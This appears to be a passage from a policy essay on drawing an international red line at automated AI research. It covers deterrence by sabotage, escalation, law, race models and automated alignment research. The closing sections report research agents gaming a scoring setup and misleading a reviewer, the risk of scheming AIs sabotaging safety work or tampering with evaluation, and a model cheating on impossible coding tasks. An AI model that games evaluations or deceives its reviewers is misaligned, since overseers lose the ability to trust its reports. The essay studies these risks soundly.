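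Her objection is strongest against a red line at superintelligence. A red line at recursion partly answers this by naming an activity, but her point about how much a state could gain still stands. As a partial exception, she allows that a state might influence a rival's decisions if it could credibly endanger what AI development depends on, such as power supplies, datacentres and advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal on that exception.

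Lonergan also separates deterrence from compellence, which means forcing a state to change something it is already doing. A warning issued before a recursion starts is deterrence, and a demand to shut one down is compellence. Gradual automation blurs the two. A developer whose AIs had taken over more of its research each month would take a warning as a demand to reverse course, and its government would find that harder to accept in public than a request not to begin. This is a reason to state the limit while people still clearly direct the work.

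She adds that the target of the threat may be a company rather than a government, and that their interests differ. A chief executive who stops development might lose the company's position for good, while a war would harm everyone. Unless the government can control its own developers, a rival's threat may persuade officials without changing what the company does.

### What the threat could achieve without stopping a project

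Hendrycks and Khoja reply to sceptics that MAIM can be useful even if a rival is determined to build superintelligence. They say the threat would steer the rival towards safer methods, reveal its intentions, and make it spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research.

Their argument about methods is the best of these, and the deterrence calculation supports it. A threat that could never persuade a state to give up AI can still persuade it to use a slower, supervised method, as long as that method has some value and nobody attacks it. In the earlier example, q needed to be only 0.4. The threat loses this effect if the saboteur also attacks supervised projects, because switching methods would then give the state no protection.

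When the threat of sabotage leads a rival to spend on hardening its datacentres, the rival's AI development slows for a while. Afterwards, sabotage is less likely to work, so the threat is weaker.

Hardening is also poor evidence of hostile intentions, because a peaceful state threatened with sabotage would want to protect itself too. Suppose 90 per cent of states seeking dominance would harden their projects, and 60 per cent of other states would too. A government that saw a 20 per cent chance that its rival was seeking dominance should raise that estimate only to 27 per cent when the rival hardens. Refusing a reasonable offer of talks or inspections would be stronger evidence.

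### What tabletop exercises have shown

Nobody has tested such a threat on a real intelligence recursion, so analysts have used games in which people play governments and companies. Abecassis reports on two, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. The result was stable, with both sides advancing more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he calls his sample limited.

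Another game, Intelligence Rising, has produced more alarming results. It typically has four teams, representing technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes turn to military action to keep the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. In their games, disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and made relations less stable. If Abecassis's Superintelligence Rising is the same game under another name, the two reports overlap.

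These findings only weakly support the claim that sabotage delays AI development. In a tabletop exercise, the rules or the organisers decide whether an attack works, so if players never halt AI development, that partly reflects what the organisers think plausible. Players also know that the game is about transformative AI, whereas real officials might doubt that it was coming, and players don't risk a real war. The games are better evidence about motives. Teams chose sabotage without being told to follow a doctrine of it, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that states would be tempted to use it. But the teams that lost ground to sabotage kept going, which counts against the prediction that the threat would make states stop.

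In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to plan an American response to a cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI agent or another source. They stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly so they could choose the right response. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that the threat of sabotage can deter without attribution, but a country that cannot identify its attacker may blame the wrong party.

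### How sabotage could escalate

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem for the threat's credibility. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on a datacentre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

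Mueller thinks attacks below some level must carry little or no risk of nuclear retaliation. Nobody, including the country under attack, can be sure in advance where that level is. The sabotage that is easiest to conceal also tends to do the least damage, so a saboteur must choose between a fairly safe attack that achieves little and a traceable one that might stop the project.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is losing the AI race from sabotaging the leader. Suppose the leader's AI programme is worth 10 to it and the follower's is worth 3. If each destroys the other's programme, the follower loses 3 and the leader loses 10. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr compared this to trading a rook for a queen. To deter the follower, the leader would have to threaten something outside AI, which is more dangerous to carry out and so harder to believe.

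AI infrastructure also serves the wider economy and the armed forces, so Delaney warns that an attack meant only to slow research might look like the start of a larger war. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to keep datacentres used for advanced AI away from cities. Delaney would also keep them apart from other critical infrastructure. Mueller notes that a state wanting to deter attacks could instead put them near civilians, so that any strike would seem likely to escalate. That might make the threat of retaliation more believable, but it would use the state's own population as a shield.

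### Refusing to be deterred

A country unwilling to live under such a threat could try to defeat it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and makes their progress hard for outsiders to judge. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits, and it would keep an American victory possible.

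Hardening lowers the chance that sabotage works, and the threat of retaliation lowers the chance that a rival tries it. If a rival is 90 per cent likely to act and 80 per cent likely to succeed, q, the chance of successful sabotage, is 0.72. If these measures cut both chances to 60 per cent, q would fall to 0.36. That is below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4 in the two examples, so it would not deter a recursion in either.

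Few people would believe that the United States would start a nuclear war over a few damaged servers, so a threat of massive retaliation would deter only large attacks. The defender would have to rely on hardening to stop small ones. Mueller points out that the defender bears the costs of hardening up front, that an attacker can look for whatever was left exposed, and that a low chance of success does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. Low-level covert interference might therefore continue whatever the defender did.

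Two RAND proposals would keep the protective measures and drop most of the threats. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress, and to build enough resilience that neither could gain from an attack. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's inability to disarm the other by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the American AI industry more resilient, and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

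These strategies would probably lower the risk of a war over AI if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects. But if both countries successfully hid and hardened their projects, neither could interrupt a recursion that the other's laboratory had lost control of. Someone who thinks a fast recursion is likely, and safe supervision of it unlikely, has reason to accept more risk of conflict to keep the ability to interrupt one.

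Delaney argues that the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how one values a future shared with China compared with one dominated by the United States. People who agreed on every fact about sabotage could still disagree about these questions. Mueller points out that, in practice, a state cannot make its projects both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

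### Whether preventive sabotage could be lawful

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen. They often rely on a formula that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in the 1840s, which requires that the need to act leave no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not.

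A recursion that will take months to produce a weapon leaves time to deliberate, so a physical attack on it would normally count as preventive. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor. The legal case for an attack would improve as the danger came closer, but sabotage is most likely to succeed early on, when that case is weakest.

A covert cyberattack that destroys equipment may count as a use of force. A smaller intrusion may not, though it can still violate the target's sovereignty. International law allows countermeasures, meaning acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, against a state that has broken an obligation. No treaty limits automated AI research, so a state does not violate one by starting a recursion. An agreed limit would give the other party lawful responses that it lacks today.

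A state could also defend sabotage by citing the danger of losing control of AI. A state may sometimes excuse an unlawful act by showing that it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers disagree about whether this could ever excuse force. The saboteur would also have to prove that the peril was imminent, the point on which AI experts disagree most.

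Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. Current law gives this claim little support. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that international law sets no limit on how heavily a state may arm itself unless the state has accepted one. Research that might lead to weapons is even further from an act of war than building them.

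The claim is more plausible as a prediction about politics. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the two governments would have to change their minds together, or one would see sabotage as self-defence while the other saw it as an unprovoked attack.

The claim that a bid for dominance is an act of war also covers more than the red line does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and an American AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. On that view, China could say that the United States has already announced such a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that slogans are not an intelligence recursion. That answer relies on the activity rather than the motive, and a state that wanted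 its threat to be predictable would do better not to mention acts of war.

### How China and Russia might see the threat

American writers have produced most of this debate, including most of its claims about what China thinks. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching, and that these experts describe a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney believes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If these accounts are right, China now has little reason to threaten sabotage or take an American threat seriously, and the common knowledge that MAIM requires does not exist.

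Differences in doctrine could cause trouble even if both sides accepted the stakes. Lonergan reports that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means for AI-enabled weapons. They would face a similar argument over how much human direction a research project needs to be permitted.

Delaney also cites Dima Adamsky's work on Russian strategy. American theorists usually say deterrence has failed once anyone uses force, while Russian strategists see it as continuing through both peace and war. A Russian official might therefore regard a limited act of sabotage as part of deterrence, and an American official might regard the same act as the start of a conflict. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete, so an escalation ladder that only Washington and Beijing understood would leave out one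 of the likelier saboteurs.

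## Whether naming the line turns it into a goal

A government that threatens to sabotage recursions has to explain why one would be so dangerous in a rival's hands. Part of the explanation is that a recursion might bring lasting dominance, and a rival that had never thought so may then want one. This finish-line worry applies even if the rival believes the threat, because it may think lasting dominance is worth the risk of sabotage.

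China may learn the most from an American announcement. If Mazarr is right that most Chinese experts expect gradual competition without a decisive moment, the United States would be telling them that it expects such a moment.

### How an announcement could backfire

The most direct effect of naming the line is to advertise the value of recursion. Governments rarely risk a confrontation over something they consider unimportant, so a rival may take a threat of sabotage as better evidence of that value than any company's forecast.

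An early announcement could also prompt a rival to rush. If a government names the line before it can detect or disrupt a crossing, a rival that wants a recursion has a reason to begin while the threat is still weak.

More cautious states may automate everything the line allows and then wait just short of it, as Iran did when it enriched uranium to just below weapons grade. None of them would have broken the limit, but each could cross it with one decision and would have to worry that another might cross first.

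Once the threshold has a name, a company could also tell investors that it was about to reach the point governments consider decisive, and an official could promise to get there before a foreign rival. Even if such statements were exaggerated, a government that had threatened to act on exactly this event could hardly dismiss them as publicity.

### When the threat outweighs the advertisement

Suppose a state thinks a recursion has a 20 per cent chance of winning it a prize worth 10 and would cost 3 to attempt. An attempt is worth 2 − 3, or −1, so the state abstains. Another government then announces a red line at recursion, and the state raises its estimate to 50 per cent. An attempt is now worth 5 − 3, or 2. If p is the state's new estimate and q is the chance that sabotage stops the attempt, it will try if

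10p(1 − q) > 3.

At p = 0.5, the state tries unless q is above 0.4. The announcing government therefore needs a fairly strong threat just to get the state to abstain, as it did before anyone threatened it.

| Rival's estimate after the announcement | Value of an attempt without sabotage | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | −1 | none |
| 33 per cent | 0.3 | 10 per cent |
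| 50 per cent | 2 | 40 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 4 | 57 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 6 | 67 per cent |

The value of q implied by Delaney's estimates of Chinese sabotage, about 0.42, would only just be enough in the third row.

Naming the line helps against a state that already planned to attempt a recursion. To a state with an estimate of 35 per cent, an attempt would be worth 0.5. If the announcement raised its estimate to 45 per cent but also brought a 40 per cent chance of successful sabotage, the attempt would be worth −0.3 and the state would stop. Whether to announce therefore depends partly on how many rivals are already planning a recursion and how many have yet to consider one.

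How much the rival's estimate rises depends on why it thinks the government made the announcement. The estimate should go from 20 to 50 per cent only if the rival believes the government is four times as likely to make the announcement when recursion is decisive as when it isn't. A rival might instead suspect that the government wanted to slow down a competitor, or mainly feared losing control. If it thought the announcement only twice as likely when recursion is decisive, its estimate would rise to 33 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of sabotage would deter it.

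The sprint happens because the government announces the line before it has prepared to enforce it. Suppose it could stop 20 per cent of attempts now but 60 per cent after a year of preparation. For a rival with an estimate of 50 per cent, an attempt is worth 1 now and −1 next year, so the rival makes its attempt now. If the government had prepared first and announced the line a year later, the rival would never have made an attempt.

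The threshold of 40 per cent also assumes that the rival has spent all 3 before sabotage stops it. If sabotage stopped the project after the rival had spent only 1, the rival would save the other 2, and q would have to be above 0.67 to deter it. Early sabotage is therefore a weaker deterrent, although it is easier to carry out.

### What rivals already know

The best evidence against the worry that naming the line turns it into a goal is that companies pursue automated research openly. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern and gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A foreign intelligence agency doesn't need a red line to learn that American companies value such a system. Meeting the target would put OpenAI within easy reach of a recursion, though the target isn't necessarily a plan for one, since the company could keep people in charge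 of the researcher.

Hendrycks and colleagues also call recursion "a powerful lure" for states that want to overtake their rivals, and say that the advantage of going first might last for years or indefinitely. They reject a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI partly because militaries "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", so each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect some states to pursue a recursion unless they are threatened with force.

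If they are right, announcing the red line would reveal little, because the states most likely to attempt a recursion already want one. But the red line would then depend heavily on the threat, because a government could not expect a rival to respect the line out of indifference to recursion.

Rivals may also know of an idea for years without acting on it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson, describes the release of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. Researchers had long speculated that letting a model compute for longer before it answered would give it new abilities. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked at scale, and competitors shifted their efforts to what Arbel and Tokson call "a confirmed target". The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months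 later.

The o1 case is good evidence that confirmation can speed up rivals, but OpenAI confirmed the idea by showing a working product. A government that drew a red line would reveal only its own belief, which could be wrong. The announcement would probably add little for governments that already follow the leading companies closely, but it could matter more to officials who doubt that AI will be decisive and to smaller powers that have not considered a recursion. If rivals learned of a successful recursion, it would give them much more reason to attempt their own than any red line would.

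### Whether the race has a finish line

Some critics of AI racing think there is no finish line to advertise. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with the space race, which had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing. They expect countries to keep accumulating military AI capabilities that rivals copy, steal or rediscover. On this view, a country could secure a lasting win only by using a temporary lead to disable its competitor permanently.

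Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise say that a race needs a clearly defined goal, and note that nobody speaks of a "GDP race". They accept that AI that let its owner dominate everyone else would be such a goal, but doubt that any single step in capability would give a developer that power. If AI progresses through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Crossing the line would then be worth much less to a developer whose rivals were close behind.

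Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that AI that improves itself might produce a durable lead. They think this would require exponential returns, which they doubt because returns to technology usually diminish and because electricity and industrial capacity would hold the leader back. Steady exponential growth would not be enough, since a lead grows only if r, the return to research in Eth and Davidson's model, is above 1. If r is below 1, reaching intelligence recursion would do little to secure a durable lead, even though the people racing towards it believe it would.

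The belief that recursion would be decisive could do harm even if it is false. Arbel and Tokson call the AI race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. One country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests more in response, and each round seems to confirm that the race is real. A government that named recursion as the decisive event could start the same cycle, with a more definite target than "winning the race". If r turned out to be below 1, that government would have encouraged states to take great risks for a lead that would not last.

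The danger of losing control would remain whatever the value of r, but uncertainty about r weakens the case for justifying the red line by describing what a state could gain by crossing it.

### Information in a race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

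Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. But it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and it has now made that victory riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out how teams behave when they know only their own capability, and when they know everyone's. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster if μ is 2 and e is 1.

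| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 per cent | 33 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Its own capability | 33 per cent | 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 per cent | 53 per cent | 67 per cent |

With two teams, knowing more makes disaster more likely. When each team knows the other's position, the leader chooses its safety level based on its margin over the runner-up. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, accepting an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

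This result is often relevant to inspections but only indirectly to red lines. "Information" in the model means how capable the teams are, whereas a red line gives information about how valuable the prize might be, which the model assumes the teams already know. The effect of extra competitors is more relevant to the finish-line worry. If an announcement drew a third country into a race between two, the chance of disaster would rise in every row. The announcement's wording could matter too. If it persuaded two rivals that losing would be as bad as a disaster, and so raised e from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster with full information would rise from 23 to 42 per cent.

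Under this model, waiting just short of the line also seems dangerous, because countries that all stopped there would be almost level. If the limit then collapsed, they would restart the race with the small margins that lead to the least safety.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from near-equality. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner half a mile from the finish might reasonably race an opponent who is still at the start, but two runners at the starting line would do better to cancel the race. Goldstein and Salib agree that the AI race has no fixed end point, but say that its rewards may grow as a lead widens, so small gains between equals may be worth the least. Their argument gives evenly matched countries a reason to make a deal, and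 the race model indicates how badly things could go if they don't. Both are reasons to name a limit while the leading countries are still close, and to pair it with an offer.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added such an offer to the same model. The winner promises a share of its prize to causes that the other competitors also value, so losing costs them less. If the winner gave away half, and everyone valued those causes as much as their own winnings, the effective enmity would halve. For two teams with full information, the chance of disaster would fall from 42 back to 23 per cent. They also found that knowing one another's capabilities often gave competitors more reason to join, so information can help when there is an agreement to sign. But they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, the same commitment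 problem that threatens any bargain over recursion.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a similar contest often chose the faster, unsafe option, even in the treatment with the highest private risk (up to 0.9). Those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead, and participants were more likely to keep choosing it after both sides had done so. A red line may therefore be least persuasive to the country that is losing, which might also find recursion most attractive as a way to catch up.

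### Why a precise threshold can help

Experiments on climate cooperation offer the best evidence for naming a line clearly. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

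When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. All ten reached it when the threshold was certain but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of ten groups contributed so little that catastrophe was certain, and the tenth still faced a 93 per cent chance of it. When both the threshold and the loss were uncertain, every group again ended in catastrophe.

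The incentives explain the difference. When the threshold was known and everyone else contributed 15 chips, a student who held back five expensive chips would save €5 but lose €15. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra expensive chip cost €0.95 after its €0.05 return and cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth only €0.15 to the buyer. The group would still have gained from each extra chip, but no student had a selfish reason to buy one.

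In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted that self-interest would support cooperation only if the threshold's range was narrower than about 16 chips. The results from 500 students fitted the prediction. With a range of 145 to 155, four of ten groups avoided catastrophe for certain and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

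These findings support defining recursion exactly rather than vaguely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Companies would be in that position if a government kept its red line deliberately ambiguous.

Refining the line later might not repair the damage. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a game in groups of six over ten rounds. Some groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240, then learned a narrower range in round six. Narrowing the range to within 10 per cent of the expected threshold improved cooperation, but not reliably, and narrowing it to within 30 per cent did not improve cooperation. Hendrycks has suggested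 that states could refine their red lines over time, and on this evidence they would need to make them quite precise. The paper also cites earlier work showing that even an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold.

In the experiments, crossing the threshold hurt every player, and nobody won a prize for pushing the group over it. This makes them a fair model of countries that fear losing control of AI, but not of countries that hope a recursion will bring dominance. If rivals include both kinds of country, a precise line might help the first kind cooperate while giving the second a precise target.

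The experiments also show people stopping right at the limit. With the threshold at 150, 56 per cent of the students contributed exactly 15 chips, and groups averaged 150.9, which left almost no margin. In both groups that failed, one member had contributed far less than promised. If all countries automated their research up to the permitted limit, they would be just as exposed to a single defector.

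### How to announce a line without selling the prize

The order of events matters most for preventing a sprint. A government should be able to detect a crossing and respond before naming the line in public. It could first warn its main rivals in private, to keep the threshold from becoming a slogan for companies or a suggestion to countries that had not thought of it. But private warnings can leak, and domestic companies can't obey a rule they haven't heard. Hendrycks and colleagues also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which a secret warning to one rival would not achieve. A private warning followed by a public rule would meet most of these needs.

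A government announcing the red line could define the forbidden activity exactly but say little about how much power it might bring. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups that knew where the threshold was cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. The announcement could justify the line by the danger of losing control, without saying that recursion would make its owner dominant.

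In the worked example, suppose the announcement raised the rival's estimate of its chance of winning to 50 per cent but also persuaded it that there was a 25 per cent chance of losing control, at a loss of 10. An attempt would be worth 5 − 2.5 − 3, or −0.5, so the rival would not make the attempt, even without a threat.

A warning about danger works only if the rival thinks its own restraint would reduce the danger. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which two governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Since everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize, it argues, both will ignore the risk. That follows if each is sure the other will go ahead, but if restraint by one makes restraint by the other more likely, both have a reason to take the risk into account.

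For this reason a government would need to apply the limit to its own developers. An American warning about recursion would sound more like an advertisement to rivals if OpenAI were still free to pursue a fully autonomous AI researcher by 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government that published a similar limit on the risk of losing control, and held its own companies to it, would give rivals some evidence that it feared the technology as well as wanted it.

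Rewarding states that stay within the limit would also help. In the main example, if crossing the line would lose a rival benefits worth 1, such as shared access to advanced models, the sabotage needed to deter it would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. This would work only if the rival believed the benefits would last.

Staged limits could reduce crowding just below the line. A developer might have to report at one level of automation, admit inspectors at a higher one and stop at a third, so it would face new obligations well before the line. Hurlstone and his co-authors describe an earlier experiment in which requiring groups to reach an intermediate target halfway through the game made them modestly more likely to reach the final one. But more stages would create more milestones, which companies might also advertise.

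A government could discourage such boasting by requiring developers to report their level of automation confidentially and by treating public claims to have passed a stage as grounds for inspection. If inspections were too burdensome, developers would stop making the claims but might also conceal the work, and rivals would lose one of the few signs they can observe from outside.

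## Deciding what automated alignment research the line should allow

If a government applied the limit to its own developers, people who share its fear of losing control would soon object that it would also stop fully autonomous alignment research. Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and several developers and researchers want AIs to do much of it because human researchers may be too few and too slow to keep up with automated AI development. But an AI that works out how to train a safer successor is helping to design the next generation, so a ban on fully autonomous AI research would cover that work. If the ban exempted safety work, inspectors would have to distinguish it from ordinary AI development, which uses the same chips, agents and code.

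### The plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI turned the idea into a formal programme in July 2023, when it announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in *Introducing Superalignment*. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Existing methods depend on people judging what an AI does, and OpenAI argued that people could not do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", scale it up with vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align superintelligence step by step.

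OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received that share. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both leaders had left. The company now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a broader goal because the name doesn't limit it to alignment.

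In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues in detail for trying. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AIs speed up the development of more capable AIs, and in the other, they speed up the work of keeping those AIs safe. If the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow and scarce people, he expects disaster unless the safety problem turns out to be small.

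If the red line also banned automated safety research, it could have to hold for much longer. For example, if making superintelligence safe takes 5,000 researcher-years, 500 people would need ten years to do the work, but only one year if AIs multiplied their output tenfold. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff they propose to last for decades.

Carlsmith's intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He reasons that building one can be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, so anyone who could do that could build the MVP first and have much faster help with the rest.

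He distinguishes this from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. Before hand-off, AIs could run the research continuously while people evaluated the results and stepped in only when they found a problem. If the red line were drawn at full autonomy, hand-off would cross it if the research shaped the next generation of AI. Whether the stage before hand-off would cross it is as unclear as in the case of the committee that meets each January to set goals.

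Carlsmith also gives reasons not to rely on this plan. People might be unable to evaluate the research. The AIs might be scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals) and might sabotage the work or hold back their best ideas. Developers might not provide enough time, staff and computing power. He thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable even if the automation worked, so his argument is a reason to combine automated safety research with limits on capability.

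Carlsmith's main point about evaluation is that some research is easier to check. Much capability research only has to raise a score on a test. A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, with experiments that others can repeat. Conceptual research, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a superhuman AI was honest, is the hardest to check because people can judge it only by thinking about it. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* doubted that effort alone could close the gap between alignment and capability research, because developers can measure progress in capability by revenue and recover from most failures, but may get only one chance with alignment.

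### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the experimental part of this plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The team, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the University of California, Berkeley, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them small openly available models to fix. They chose ten failures, including deception, invented facts, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

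Agents surveyed the published research on each failure, and then five other agents worked on that failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from a separate evaluator. Agents could also read and extend each other's work.

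The score measured how far the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The evaluator combined three to five tests using a geometric mean, so closing 40 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would count as 20 per cent, and no improvement on just one test would make the total zero. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly reduced a model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

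For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a test they had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the reported rate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, not counting the chips used for training. One researcher earned $1,200 for eight hours.

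Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring inflates it. The 28 people may also not have been the strongest researchers. The result does support a division of labour in which people choose the tests and refine the most promising of the many methods that agents produce.

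In another comparison, 30 runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This does not show that human direction is unnecessary, because both groups had read the same human research, and people had in effect already set the direction through that literature, the choice of failures and the tests. In a trial on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents also tended to copy established approaches, and 98 per cent of their methods on sycophancy built on the same published idea.

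The experiment came closest to recursion in a smaller trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues let it write training data but not new training methods. The trial shows that an AI can do part of the work of preparing its successor when people set the goal, the method and the test.

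The study does not show that a chain of AIs could keep each successor safe. The agents worked on failures that people already knew how to measure, and they would have had no test to improve on for a new kind of failure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks. They also expect the method to slow down as the problems get harder, because half-hour experiments can't reveal failures that may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If capability research keeps its quick feedback, safety research could fall behind even if AIs do both.

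A monitor flagged the agents for cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best relied on cheating. The monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots and have missed other cases. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

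### Why this may not carry over to a recursion

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could badly mislead people even if no AI is scheming. They imagine each generation of AI helping to judge whether the next is safe to use. That judgement involves steps with no agreed test, such as deciding how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a strong one, and people often get such questions wrong.

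In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but an error in alignment research could come to light only after developers had put a dangerous AI to use. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones, because if developers train AIs to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. They cite cases where AI cheating was still easy to see, including Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat on 45 per cent of a set of impossible coding tasks.

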